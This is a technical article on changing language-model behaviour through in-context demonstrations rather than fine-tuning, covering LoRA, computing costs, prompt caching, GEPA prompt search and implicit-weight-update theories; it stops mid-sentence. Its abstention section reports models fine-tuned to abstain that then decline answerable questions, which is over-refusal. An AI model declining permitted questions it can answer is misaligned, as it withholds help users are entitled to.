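# In-context learning as a way to change the behaviour of language models without updating their parameters: strengths and limits

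## What in-context learning is, and how it differs from retraining

In-context learning changes a language model's behaviour through text in its prompt, without changing the model's parameters. For example, if a prompt contains a few film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by an unlabelled review, the model will usually continue the pattern and label the new one. The main alternative, fine-tuning, changes the parameters by training an existing model further on new data. Either method can make a model adopt a new format or decline certain questions, but they differ in cost, in what else they change and in how long the effect lasts.

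### How a language model produces text

Given some text, a large language model computes a probability for every possible next piece. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, presented in 2020, has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers. In each layer, a step called attention scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes information from the high-scoring tokens into the current token's vector. Another step transforms each vector on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. This computation, from tokens to probabilities, is called a forward pass. A program then picks a next token,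 appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The parameters, also called weights, determine how the model turns vectors into scores and mixtures. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. They stay fixed while the model is in use, but the model computes its attention scores afresh from whatever text it has, so an extra paragraph in the prompt can change the output. The text must fit in the context window, the amount a model can take into account at one time. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, and some later models take millions.

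### What training adds

The parameters start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them over a great deal of text. The model makes a forward pass on a passage whose next token the trainers already have. A formula called the loss then measures how poor the prediction was, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.9 a loss of about 0.1. Next comes the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter, which records how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Computing it takes a pass backwards through the layers, known as backpropagation. The training program then shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

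$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The resulting model's prior is what it tends to do before seeing any demonstrations.

### Demonstrations and few-shot prompts

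A demonstration is an example in the prompt that pairs an input with the output wanted for it. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, define the method by a set of $k$ demonstrations and an optional instruction $I$, which go into the prompt ahead of a new input $x$. In notation close to that of *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2024), the model draws its answer $y$ from

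$$p_\theta\big(y \mid I, (x_1,y_1), \dots, (x_k,y_k), x\big)$$

In-context learning adds demonstrations $D$ to the input $x$, and the model predicts the output $y$ from $p_\theta(y \mid D, x)$ with its parameters $\theta$ unchanged. Fine-tuning replaces $\theta$ with $\theta + \Delta\theta$, after which the model can be given $x$ alone and predict from $p_{\theta + \Delta\theta}(y \mid x)$.

A prompt with an instruction but no demonstrations is zero-shot, a prompt with one demonstration is one-shot, and a prompt with several is few-shot. These terms cause some confusion. Some researchers have used "zero-shot" to mean without gradient updates, even when the prompt contains examples. Dong and colleagues point out that "few-shot learning" in machine learning generally normally means adapting the parameters to a small number of examples.

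Until 2020 the standard method was to train a model on general text and then fine-tune it for each task, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3, gave in-context learning its name and tested the model on over two dozen datasets without fine-tuning. They usually fitted 10 to 100 demonstrations into the context window. On TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, which equalled or beat the best fine-tuned models that also answered without consulting documents. On many other tasks it stayed well behind fine-tuned models. The paper left open whether the model learns anything new from a prompt or only recognises a task it met in training, and later theories of how prompts work differ on much the same point.

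### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning of a large model yields a second model of the same size. For GPT-3 that means another 350 gigabytes for every task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper variant called low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Only $B$ and $A$ receive gradient updates. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. In GPT-3, the relevant square matrices have 12,288 rows and about 151 million entries each. If $B$ has four columns and $A$ four rows, they have 98,304 entries in total. Hu and colleagues adapted two of the matrices that compute attention in each layer, and the file for one task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

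An operator can merge LoRA's update $BA$ into the weights, or subtract it to recover the original model. A LoRA update can therefore be undone, as a prompt can. LoRA is still fine-tuning, though, because it needs training pairs, a loss and a gradient, and the model computes with different weights while the adapter is attached.

### A model that guesses

Language models often answer when they have no good answer to give. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test that spans 20 datasets, leading models of the time were nearly perfect at holding back on one dataset and almost never held back on another, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Suppose a user asks such a model who painted the sign of a village inn in 1820, and it supplies a name from nowhere. Someone who would prefer an admission of ignorance could put four demonstrations ahead of the question:

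| Input | Output wanted |
|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra |
| Who was the first harbourmaster of Whitby? | I don't know |
| Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Mercury |
| What did a loaf cost in Ludlow market in May 1794? | I don't know |

In the forward pass, the model now processes these pairs as well as the new question, and attention carries information from them to the point where the answer begins. If the prompt works, "I don't know" becomes more probable than an invented name.

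Four example pairs may not work as intended, because they fit more than one rule. The rule could be "decline when you lack the answer", "decline anything about English local history" or "decline every second question". Models differ in how they use such examples. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in which copying an example and applying a rule lead to different answers. One prompt defined endings for made-up words (-or for big, -um for one, -nak for many), gave "big one zud" as zud-or-um, and asked for "big many wug". Applying the rule gives wug-or-nak, while copying the nearest example gives wug-or-um. Of 17 models, six strongly favoured the copied form and eight the correct one, with three in between. Size alone did not explain the difference. Pythia-12B copied, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh of the parameters, applied the rule.

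Only the text has to be stored here, as a few hundred characters in a document or in the code that sends the request. The weights file does not change. The vectors the model computes from the four pairs stay in working memory while it answers, and if a later request leaves out the pairs, the model goes back to guessing.

Fine-tuning for the same purpose starts with many more question-and-response pairs. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model, each TriviaQA question ten times. If all ten answers were right, they counted the question as known and used one of the model's correct answers as the target. Otherwise the target was a fixed refusal. They then trained the model on these pairs. The best trained version answered correctly or declined when it should on 78.96% of the test questions. But ordinary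 fine-tuning also made the model decline questions it had been able to answer. Another kind of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced this problem.

Retraining on the question-and-answer pairs changes the weights, and the change is saved as a new model file or an adapter. Deleting the pairs afterwards does not undo it. Everyone who later uses that file gets the new behaviour, including the unwanted part of it, whatever the prompt.

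Fine-tuning can have large unwanted effects. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, including a three-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to abstain. Its rate of correct abstention was 89.3%, against 35.7% for the original model. However, it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy over all of them fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. This drop came from answering less often, since its accuracy on the questions it attempted was about the same as before (52.2% against 50.3%). These figures don't prove that four demonstrations in the prompt would strike a better balance, because a prompt can also make a model over-cautious.

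### Instructions, soft prompts and steering vectors

Instructions and demonstrations are both text that leaves the weights unchanged, and Brown and colleagues count both as in-context learning. An instruction describes the behaviour, whereas a demonstration gives an example of it, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other. Cheng and colleagues also tried an instruction, telling the model to reply only "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. This helped somewhat, but the model still guessed at many questions and declined others that it could answer.

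*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a test of three OpenAI models on 100 questions that called for abstention. Without an instruction about abstaining, the models declined none of them. With one, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62. A model that refused every question would also have scored 100, so the test is a better measure of whether models follow the instruction than of whether they can judge which questions to decline. Models also need earlier training to follow instructions. A base model, which lacks that training, may continue the text in the style of the instruction, though it can still pick up a pattern from examples, as GPT-3 did.

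A soft prompt goes before the input, as a demonstration would, but consists of vectors that need not match any word. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze Google's T5 model and used gradient descent to adjust only these vectors. For the 11-billion-parameter version, a prompt of five vectors contained 20,480 trained numbers. Because the model's weights do not change, a soft prompt is as easy to remove as a demonstration. But training one requires gradients, and Lester and colleagues could not interpret the resulting vectors, apart from traces of the class labels that some had started from.

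A steering vector is a direction $d$ that a program adds, multiplied by a chosen strength $m$, to the model's internal vectors at some layer during the forward pass, so that $v$ becomes $v + m \cdot d$ (notation from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025). To find the direction, researchers compare two sets of texts. In the recipe of *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026), one set of prompts induces a trait and another suppresses it. The model writes a completion for each prompt, and a second model removes completions that are incoherent or off target. The steering vector is the average internal vector of one set minus that of the other. For the guessing model, the two sets would be answers that admit ignorance and answers that bluff. This recipe needs no gradient and doesn't change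 the weights, but it does need access to the model's internals, and it produces a list of numbers rather than readable text like the four questions in the prompt.

### The case for the method

The argument for changing behaviour with demonstrations has four premises.

1. In-context learning needs no gradient. This follows from the definition, and both Dong and colleagues and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) count it as a saving in computation. The demonstrations do take up room in the prompt, and the model has to process them at each request.

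2. The weights do not change, so nothing else is disturbed. The first half is true by definition, and it rules out parameter side effects, which are unintended changes in behaviour that come from altering the weights and stay until someone alters them again. The second half is an inference. While the demonstrations are in the prompt they can affect questions they were not about, an effect known as behavioural spill-over, and only experiments can tell how often that happens.

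3. People can read the change and so can adjust it. Dong and colleagues call demonstrations "an interpretable interface" because they are in ordinary language and anyone can edit them. What people read, strictly, is the cause of the change. As the harbourmaster and the loaf of bread suggest, a person can understand every word of a prompt and still mistake the rule that the model will follow.

4. It is strong enough for the purpose. The other premises would hold for a prompt that had no effect whatever, so the practical value of the method depends on this one, and the answer varies with the purpose. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, Lester and colleagues put GPT-3 with demonstrations at 71.8 and a fine-tuned T5 with a sixteenth of the parameters at 89.3. Those are models from 2020 and earlier, and the size of the gap today depends on the task and on the model's prior.

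## What is saved by computing no gradients, and what is paid instead

In-context learning requires no further training, but it gives the model more text to process on every call. Whether it saves computation overall depends on the length of the demonstrations, the number of calls and whether the model has to reprocess the same text each time.

### A training step and a prompted call

A fine-tuning step begins with a forward pass over some training examples. The program keeps the intermediate vectors from every layer, called activations, because the backward pass needs them to compute the gradient. An optimiser then turns the gradient into changes to the parameters. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients (the momentum) and one of their squares (the variance), and uses both to set the size of the next change.

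A prompted call runs only forward passes, first over the prompt and then for each token of the answer. It computes no loss or gradients and uses no optimiser, so the program can discard most activations as soon as the next layer has used them.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, counts the computation saved by not computing gradients. For a square weight matrix with $n$ rows, the forward pass takes $n^2$ multiplications, each with an addition. The backward pass takes another $n^2$ to carry the gradient to the previous layer and $n^2$ more to find the gradient of the matrix. Training therefore takes three times as much computation per token as a forward pass. If a multiplication and its addition count as two operations, a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations per token to run and $6N$ to train. *DATE-LM* (2025) gives the same estimates.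 These estimates leave out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which matter more as texts get longer.

The saving in memory is larger. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, gives the usual breakdown for Adam. For a model of 7 billion parameters it comes to:

| Held in memory | Bytes per parameter | To train | To run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (16-bit) | 2 | 14 GB | 14 GB |
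| Gradients (16-bit) | 2 | 14 GB | – |
| More precise copy of the weights (32-bit) | 4 | 28 GB | – |
| Momentum | 4 | 28 GB | – |
| Variance | 4 | 28 GB | – |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB | 14 GB |

Training keeps the 32-bit copy because many updates are so small that 16-bit rounding would erase them. Activations need memory beyond the 112 GB, and the amount grows with the number of examples in each step. Newer optimisers need less memory. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cuts the 16 bytes per parameter to 7, or to 5 if the program discards each gradient after using it. It reduced peak memory for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, from 175 to 113 GiB with no measurable loss of quality.

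LoRA closes much of the memory gap, because only its thin matrices need gradients and optimiser state. *LoRAFusion* (2025) puts the reduction at nearly eightfold, not counting activations. The program still has to store those, and *FedQuad* (2025) found that they took up most of the memory in LoRA training. In a test on Llama-2-7B that *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) cites, full fine-tuning took about 60 GB and LoRA about 23 GB, which fits on one high-end consumer graphics card. (The 60 GB is well under 112, probably because that run stored more of its numbers in 16 bits.)

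LoRA saves less computation than memory. It skips computing the gradient of the large matrix but must still pass gradients back through it, so it needs slightly more than two thirds as many operations as full fine-tuning, or about $4N$ per token. The timings in *FedQuad* are consistent with this, as a training step on RoBERTa-large, a small older model, fell from 1,002 to 699 milliseconds.

### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

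Suppose that fine-tuning takes three passes over 5,000 examples of 100 tokens each, or 1.5 million tokens in all. The alternative is a prompt with 3,000 tokens of demonstrations. After $c$ calls the two have used the same computation if

$$6N \times 1{,}500{,}000 = 2N \times 3{,}000 \times c$$

which gives $c = 1{,}500$. For a model of 7 billion parameters, each side is then about $6.3 \times 10^{16}$ operations, but $N$ cancels, so the break-even is the same for a model of any size. With LoRA's $4N$ it falls to about 1,000 calls. A short prompt lasts much longer. The four questions and answers about Canberra, Whitby, Mercury and Ludlow come to roughly 100 tokens, and the model could process them 45,000 times for the price of the full fine-tuning run.

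This calculation leaves out several things. It counts operations, not money, and training needs more memory, so it may need more or larger processors for the same number of operations. It also omits the work of collecting the 5,000 examples and the further training runs that are usually needed, and it assumes that both methods work equally well. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave both methods the same data but found it hard to equalise computation, since one method needs more in training and the other needs more in use. The largest omission makes prompting look worse than it is, because the calculation includes the full processing of the demonstrations on every call, and a provider can avoid most of that work.

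### Caching the demonstrations

In each attention layer, the model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. For a later token, it also computes a query, which it compares with the earlier keys to score their relevance. It then uses the scores to mix the corresponding values into the later token's vector. Since a token can draw only on what comes before it, the keys and values of the demonstrations do not depend on the question that follows. A program can therefore compute them once and store them in a key-value cache for reuse. In an example from OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, the model has already related "bank" to "river" in the cached text, so new tokens can use that result without the model computing it again.

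The cache takes up memory. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes:

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

That is 128 KiB per token, or about 0.4 GB for 3,000 tokens. The model must still compare each new token with all 3,000 keys, which adds about a tenth to the computation for that token.

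Prompt caching extends this across requests. If a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider reuses the stored vectors and charges less for that part. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), this can also cut the delay by up to 80%. OpenAI introduced prompt caching with a 50% discount for GPT-4o and other models of that time (*Prompt Caching in the API*). Discounts have since grown. Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8.00 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million cached ones, a 95% discount.

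Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists prices for Claude Fable 5.2 of $8 per million ordinary input tokens, $10 per million tokens written to the cache and $0.20 per million read from it. At those prices, including 3,000 tokens of demonstrations in each of 1,500 calls costs $36 without caching. With caching, the demonstrations cost 3 cents in the first call and 0.06 cents in each later one, for a total of 93 cents. If caching reduced computation by as much as it reduces the price, in-context learning would break even with fine-tuning at about 60,000 calls instead of 1,500.

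These savings have conditions. Anthropic's cache expires five minutes after its last use by default, though customers can pay more to extend this to an hour. The newest Claude models do not cache prompts of under 512 tokens, and OpenAI sets the minimum at 1,024 for GPT-5.6 and later, so the four questions on their own would be too short. The match must also be exact, so a timestamp before the demonstrations makes every request miss the cache. Bills fall by less than the advertised discount because new text and answers are still charged at full price. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 10–45% with prompts of 500 tokens and 54–89% with prompts of 50,000. A cached prompt also takes up as much of the context window as an uncached one and carries the same risk of the errors that long prompts can cause.

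### The case that fine-tuning is cheaper

Before caching was a standard service, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) argued in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* that few-shot prompting was more expensive than fine-tuning. They fine-tuned T0, an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on many tasks, by learning a small set of vectors that rescale its activations. On nine datasets, the fine-tuned model reached 72.4% accuracy, against 66.6% for GPT-3 with demonstrations. T0 used $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ operations per answer, while GPT-3 used $1.4 \times 10^{15}$, over a thousand times as many. Training T0 took only about as many operations as 20 GPT-3 calls, or half an hour on one processor at roughly $2.

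That thousandfold gap combines two differences. GPT-3's input was 40 times as long, because it had to process 41 demonstrations of about 98 tokens each as well as the question. GPT-3 also used about 32 times as much computation per token, because it has 16 times as many parameters as T0, and T0 uses only about half of its own on any one token. Liu and colleagues pointed out that caching would save only the first factor. They were right about those two models, but the factor of 32 comes from the difference between the models rather than from the demonstrations, and on a single model caching removes most of the extra computation.

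"Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning" also objects that caching can take too much memory. In an extreme case, with 32 demonstrations of 512 tokens each, GPT-3's cache would take up 144 gigabytes. Llama-3-8B needs 1/72 as much memory per token, because it has a third as many layers, stores a twelfth as many keys and values in each, and uses 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. The paper's accuracy result is harder to dismiss. T0 did worse with demonstrations than with no examples at all, so reducing the computation they require would not have made them useful for that model.

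### Access and speed of revision

Many of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, so customers cannot compute gradients for them but can still prompt them, which requires only sending text. Customers can fine-tune such a model only if the developer offers this as a service, and the developer may stop offering it. OpenAI announced restrictions on self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026. According to *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, existing customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, and after that nobody can. Models already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model. Prompting has less of an advantage when a model's weights are public, because anyone with the hardware can train the model, and one server can run many LoRA adapters side by side.

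Prompts are also quicker to revise. If the answer about the Ludlow loaf turns out to be in a surviving account book, someone can replace "I don't know" with the price, and the next call will use it. The edit invalidates the cache from that point on, but rewriting it on the next call costs only cents. After fine-tuning, the same correction requires another training run. Someone should test the result either way, and when the edit is quick, testing may take most of the time.

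### Searching for a better prompt

A program can also do the revising. *P^2O* (2026) describes prompt optimisation as a search through possible texts that treats the model as a fixed black box. The aim is to find the prompt $z$ with the highest expected score:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(M(z,x))\big]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x$ an input and $\mu$ a function that marks the output. A soft prompt has a similar aim, but finding one takes gradients. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use a language model to propose the changes instead. Their method works as follows:

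1. The program splits the training examples into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the starting prompt on the selection set.
2. It picks a prompt to revise from those with the best score on at least one selection example. Prompts that lead on more examples have a higher chance.
3. It runs this prompt on three feedback examples and records the reasoning, the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
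4. A language model receives the record and the current prompt, and writes a new version.
5. The program tries the new version on the same three examples. If the score improves, the new version joins the pool and the program scores it on the selection set.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out, and the program returns the prompt with the best average.

The second step stops the search from settling too early on one idea. When the program always revised the prompt with the best average, the gain over four tasks was 6.05 points, compared with 12.44 for the full method.

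In one task, the model had to write a second search query after reading a summary of the first result. The starting prompt was a single line telling it to write the query from the question and the summary. The final prompt was a page long and included advice to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the question was about the whole Madeira archipelago but the summary gave the population of only one parish, the query should ask about the archipelago.

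Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on Qwen3 8B. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, then uses gradients to make the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each task, where a rollout is one run on one example, including scoring the answer.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
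|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (hiding private details in a query) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
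| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score candidate prompts. The rollout count excludes the calls in which a model rewrites the prompt.

GRPO learned from a single number per answer, while GEPA also had text to work with, so GEPA's lead doesn't establish that prompts are a better place to store a skill than weights. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where that lead was largest, the text named the documents the model still had to find. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests that richer feedback could improve a search whether it changes prompts or weights, and cites other comparisons in which reinforcement learning did better. GRPO's clear win on competition mathematics also suggests that some gains are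 hard to put into an instruction.

GEPA also works on closed models. On GPT-4.1 Mini it raised the average from 53.03 to 65.22, at a cost of $86 for all six tasks. Prompts GEPA had found using Qwen3 8B, applied unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.03, so prompts optimized for one model can still help another.

GEPA produces mostly instructions. MIPROv2, an older method, searches for instructions and demonstrations together, taking its demonstrations from the model's own successful runs. Its average score was lower than GEPA's on both Qwen3 8B (47.84) and GPT-4.1 Mini (58.67), and its prompts were up to nine times as long. Earlier studies had often found that choosing good demonstrations helped more than rewording instructions. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to newer models being better at following instructions, and partly to their own method.

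GEPA's later results vary with the task. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA needed only two revisions to raise a DeepSeek model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8% and cut its average response time from 65.9 to 45.8 seconds. Several of the new rules concerned the form of the answer, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. On a more varied set of reasoning problems, *p1* (2026) found that GEPA barely improved on the original model and tended to memorise its training examples. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a search run by an AI agent that beat GEPA on every task tested, with the same number of calls to the model and for less than $20 a run.

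A search that lengthens the prompt also adds computation each time the prompt is used. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA rewrote a prompt for a model that reviews another model's use of software tools. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points on requests that called for a tool and 2.8 points on those that did not, while the prompt grew from 358 tokens to 1,599. Without caching, every later review has to process about four and a half times as many instruction tokens.

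## How fixed weights can produce changed behaviour

The four questions about Canberra, Whitby, Mercury and Ludlow can make a model decline to guess without changing its weights. There are two main accounts of how this could work. In one, the demonstrations have the same effect as a small change to the weights that lasts for a single prediction. In the other, the model learned the patterns of many kinds of text during training, and it uses the demonstrations to infer which kind it is continuing. Both accounts imply that the change is temporary, but under either one it could extend beyond the kinds of questions the demonstrations covered.

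### Demonstrations as an implicit weight update

Nearly all large language models are transformers, in which each layer applies attention and then a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately, first multiplying it by a matrix $W$. The demonstrations can therefore affect this network's output only through the vector that attention produces.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a change to $W$ could replace the demonstrations exactly. Let $x$ be a token of the new question and $D$ the demonstrations. $A(x)$ is the vector that attention produces at $x$ without the demonstrations, and $A(D,x)$ is the vector it produces with them. The rest of the question is present in both cases. If $T_W$ is the output of the whole block, then

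$$T_W(D,x) = T_{W+\Delta W}(x), \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W\big(A(D,x)-A(x)\big)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}$$

Here $A(x)^{\top}$ is the vector $A(x)$ written as a row, and $\lVert A(x)\rVert^2$ is its squared length, which must not be zero. The numerator is a column times a row, so $\Delta W$ has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row.

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ produces the factor $A(x)^{\top}A(x)$, which equals $\lVert A(x)\rVert^2$ and cancels the denominator. This leaves $W(A(D,x)-A(x))$, so the changed matrix turns $A(x)$ into $WA(D,x)$. The rest of the network then receives the same numbers as it would with the demonstrations present. Of the many matrices that would do this, $\Delta W$ has the smallest sum of squared entries.

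For example, suppose the vectors have only two entries and $W$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Attention gives $(1,0)$ without the demonstrations and $(1,0.5)$ with them. The difference is $(0,0.5)$, and the squared length of $(1,0)$ is 1, so

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W+\Delta W)\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

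The update does not change the matrix's output for $(0,1)$, because that vector is orthogonal to $(1,0)$. In any number of dimensions, the same is true of every vector orthogonal to $A(x)$.

Demonstrations may still affect unrelated questions, because each query has its own update. Suppose that the attention output for a second question is $(0,1)$ without the demonstrations and $(0.3,1)$ with them. Its update has the single entry 0.3, in the upper right corner. The first update would have had no effect on this question, but the demonstrations do change its output. Their effect on behaviour for another question therefore depends on how far they change the attention output for that question. Ordinary attention gives every token it can draw on a weight above zero, so some change is normal, and only experiments can show whether it is large enough to alter the answer.

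The theorem establishes more firmly that the change lasts only while the demonstrations are in the context. Without them, $A(D,x)$ is the same as $A(x)$, so the formula gives an update of zero. Nothing needs to be undone, since Dherin and colleagues stress that the update is "never performed on the hardware". The model runs its ordinary forward pass, and the update describes a different computation that would have had the same result.

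Making the change permanent would lose this exactness. In the two-dimensional case, one matrix with both entries, 0.5 and 0.3, reproduces the effect on both questions. But if a third question gives $(1,1)$ with or without the demonstrations, that matrix changes the output to $(1.3,1.5)$. Dherin and colleagues fitted one fixed update to up to 100 queries in a one-block transformer trained on regression problems. The more queries they used, the more closely the patched model matched the prompted one on new queries, but the match remained approximate. Such an update alters the weights, so it can have parameter side effects.

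### From one block to a whole model

In real transformers, a skip connection carries the attention output around the feed-forward network and adds it to the result, so changing $W$ alone is not enough. The full version of the theorem also adds a constant vector to each block's output. Dherin and colleagues compare this to a steering vector. In a ten-block transformer trained on regression, the outputs with a prompt and with the equivalent updates instead differed by about one part in a million.

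The theorem originally covered only the last token and the first block. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it to every token position, to later blocks and to the standard arrangement of skip connections and normalisation. The update differs at each position. The paper's tests again used regression, with a five-block transformer, and covered only one step of text generation.

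Models such as Gemma and Llama have no constant term at the output that could absorb the extra vector. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* that changes to other parameters can have the same effect. They tested this on Gemma 3 1B with prompts such as a request for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of an annoyed robot. With 32-bit numbers, the model with updated weights chose the same token as the prompted model at every step. With 16-bit numbers, the choices matched 87.5% of the time, and a more stable form of the update raised this to 100%. They had to recompute the update for every token, which takes a forward pass with the full prompt, so the method saves no computation.

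### Whether the model runs gradient descent

If a prompt is equivalent to a weight update, it might be equivalent to the kind of update that training makes. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) presents a case where this is exactly true. The case uses linear attention, which multiplies each value by its raw score, whereas ordinary attention first converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one.

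Suppose the task is to find a slope $w$ such that $y = wx$, and the demonstrations pair 1 with 2 and 2 with 4. Gradient descent starts from $w = 0$ and uses half the average squared error as its loss. The gradient at $w = 0$ is $-(1\times2+2\times4)/2 = -5$. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.4, one step moves $w$ to 2, so the prediction for a new input of 3 is 6.

Linear attention can reach the same answer without ever computing a slope. Let the inputs 1 and 2 serve as keys, the outputs 2 and 4 as values, and the new input 3 as the query. The scores are $3\times1=3$ and $3\times2=6$, and the weighted sum of the values is $3\times2+6\times4=30$. Multiplying by $\eta/N$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, gives $0.2\times30=6$. The two results agree for any demonstrations and any step size, because both methods calculate

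$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

These weights are chosen by hand, but von Oswald and colleagues also trained small linear-attention models on regression problems. A trained one-layer model behaved almost exactly like one step of gradient descent. Models with several layers learned a refinement that beat plain gradient descent. They describe their findings as explaining only part of a complex process.

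Dherin and colleagues recover the same exact step from their own formula, again for linear attention with chosen weights. For attention in general, they add the prompt's tokens one at a time and show that each change in the implicit update can be written as a gradient step. But they point out that this form follows algebraically from adding up changes. For example, if a weight $w$ goes from 3 to 5, the change can be described as a gradient step of size 1 on the loss $-2w$. The result holds even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so it cannot by itself explain why demonstrations help. Their experiments are better evidence of learning. In a transformer trained on regression, the implicit updates reduced the error much as real fine-tuning on the same examples did, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions.

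The case that in-context learning works by gradient descent is weak for models trained on ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared von Oswald and colleagues' construction with LLaMa-7B. At that model's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the constructed matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. The construction also contains the factor $\eta/N$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, and it is unclear how fixed weights could adapt to that number. In addition, the order of the demonstrations affects in-context learning but not a gradient step, which averages over all its examples. Shen and colleagues confirmed the effect of order on a news-classification task by giving the model the same eight demonstrations in ten different orders. They concluded that the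 equivalence is still an open hypothesis. The objection about order does not apply to Dherin and colleagues' theorem, because reordering the demonstrations can change the attention output and with it the implicit update.

### Demonstrations as evidence

In the Bayesian account, the training data contains many kinds of text from the internet, and a model that can tell which kind it is reading will predict the next token better. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) call these kinds latent concepts in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. One such concept is the Wikipedia biography, which usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model that has inferred this concept can complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

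Writing $c$ for a concept, the formula is

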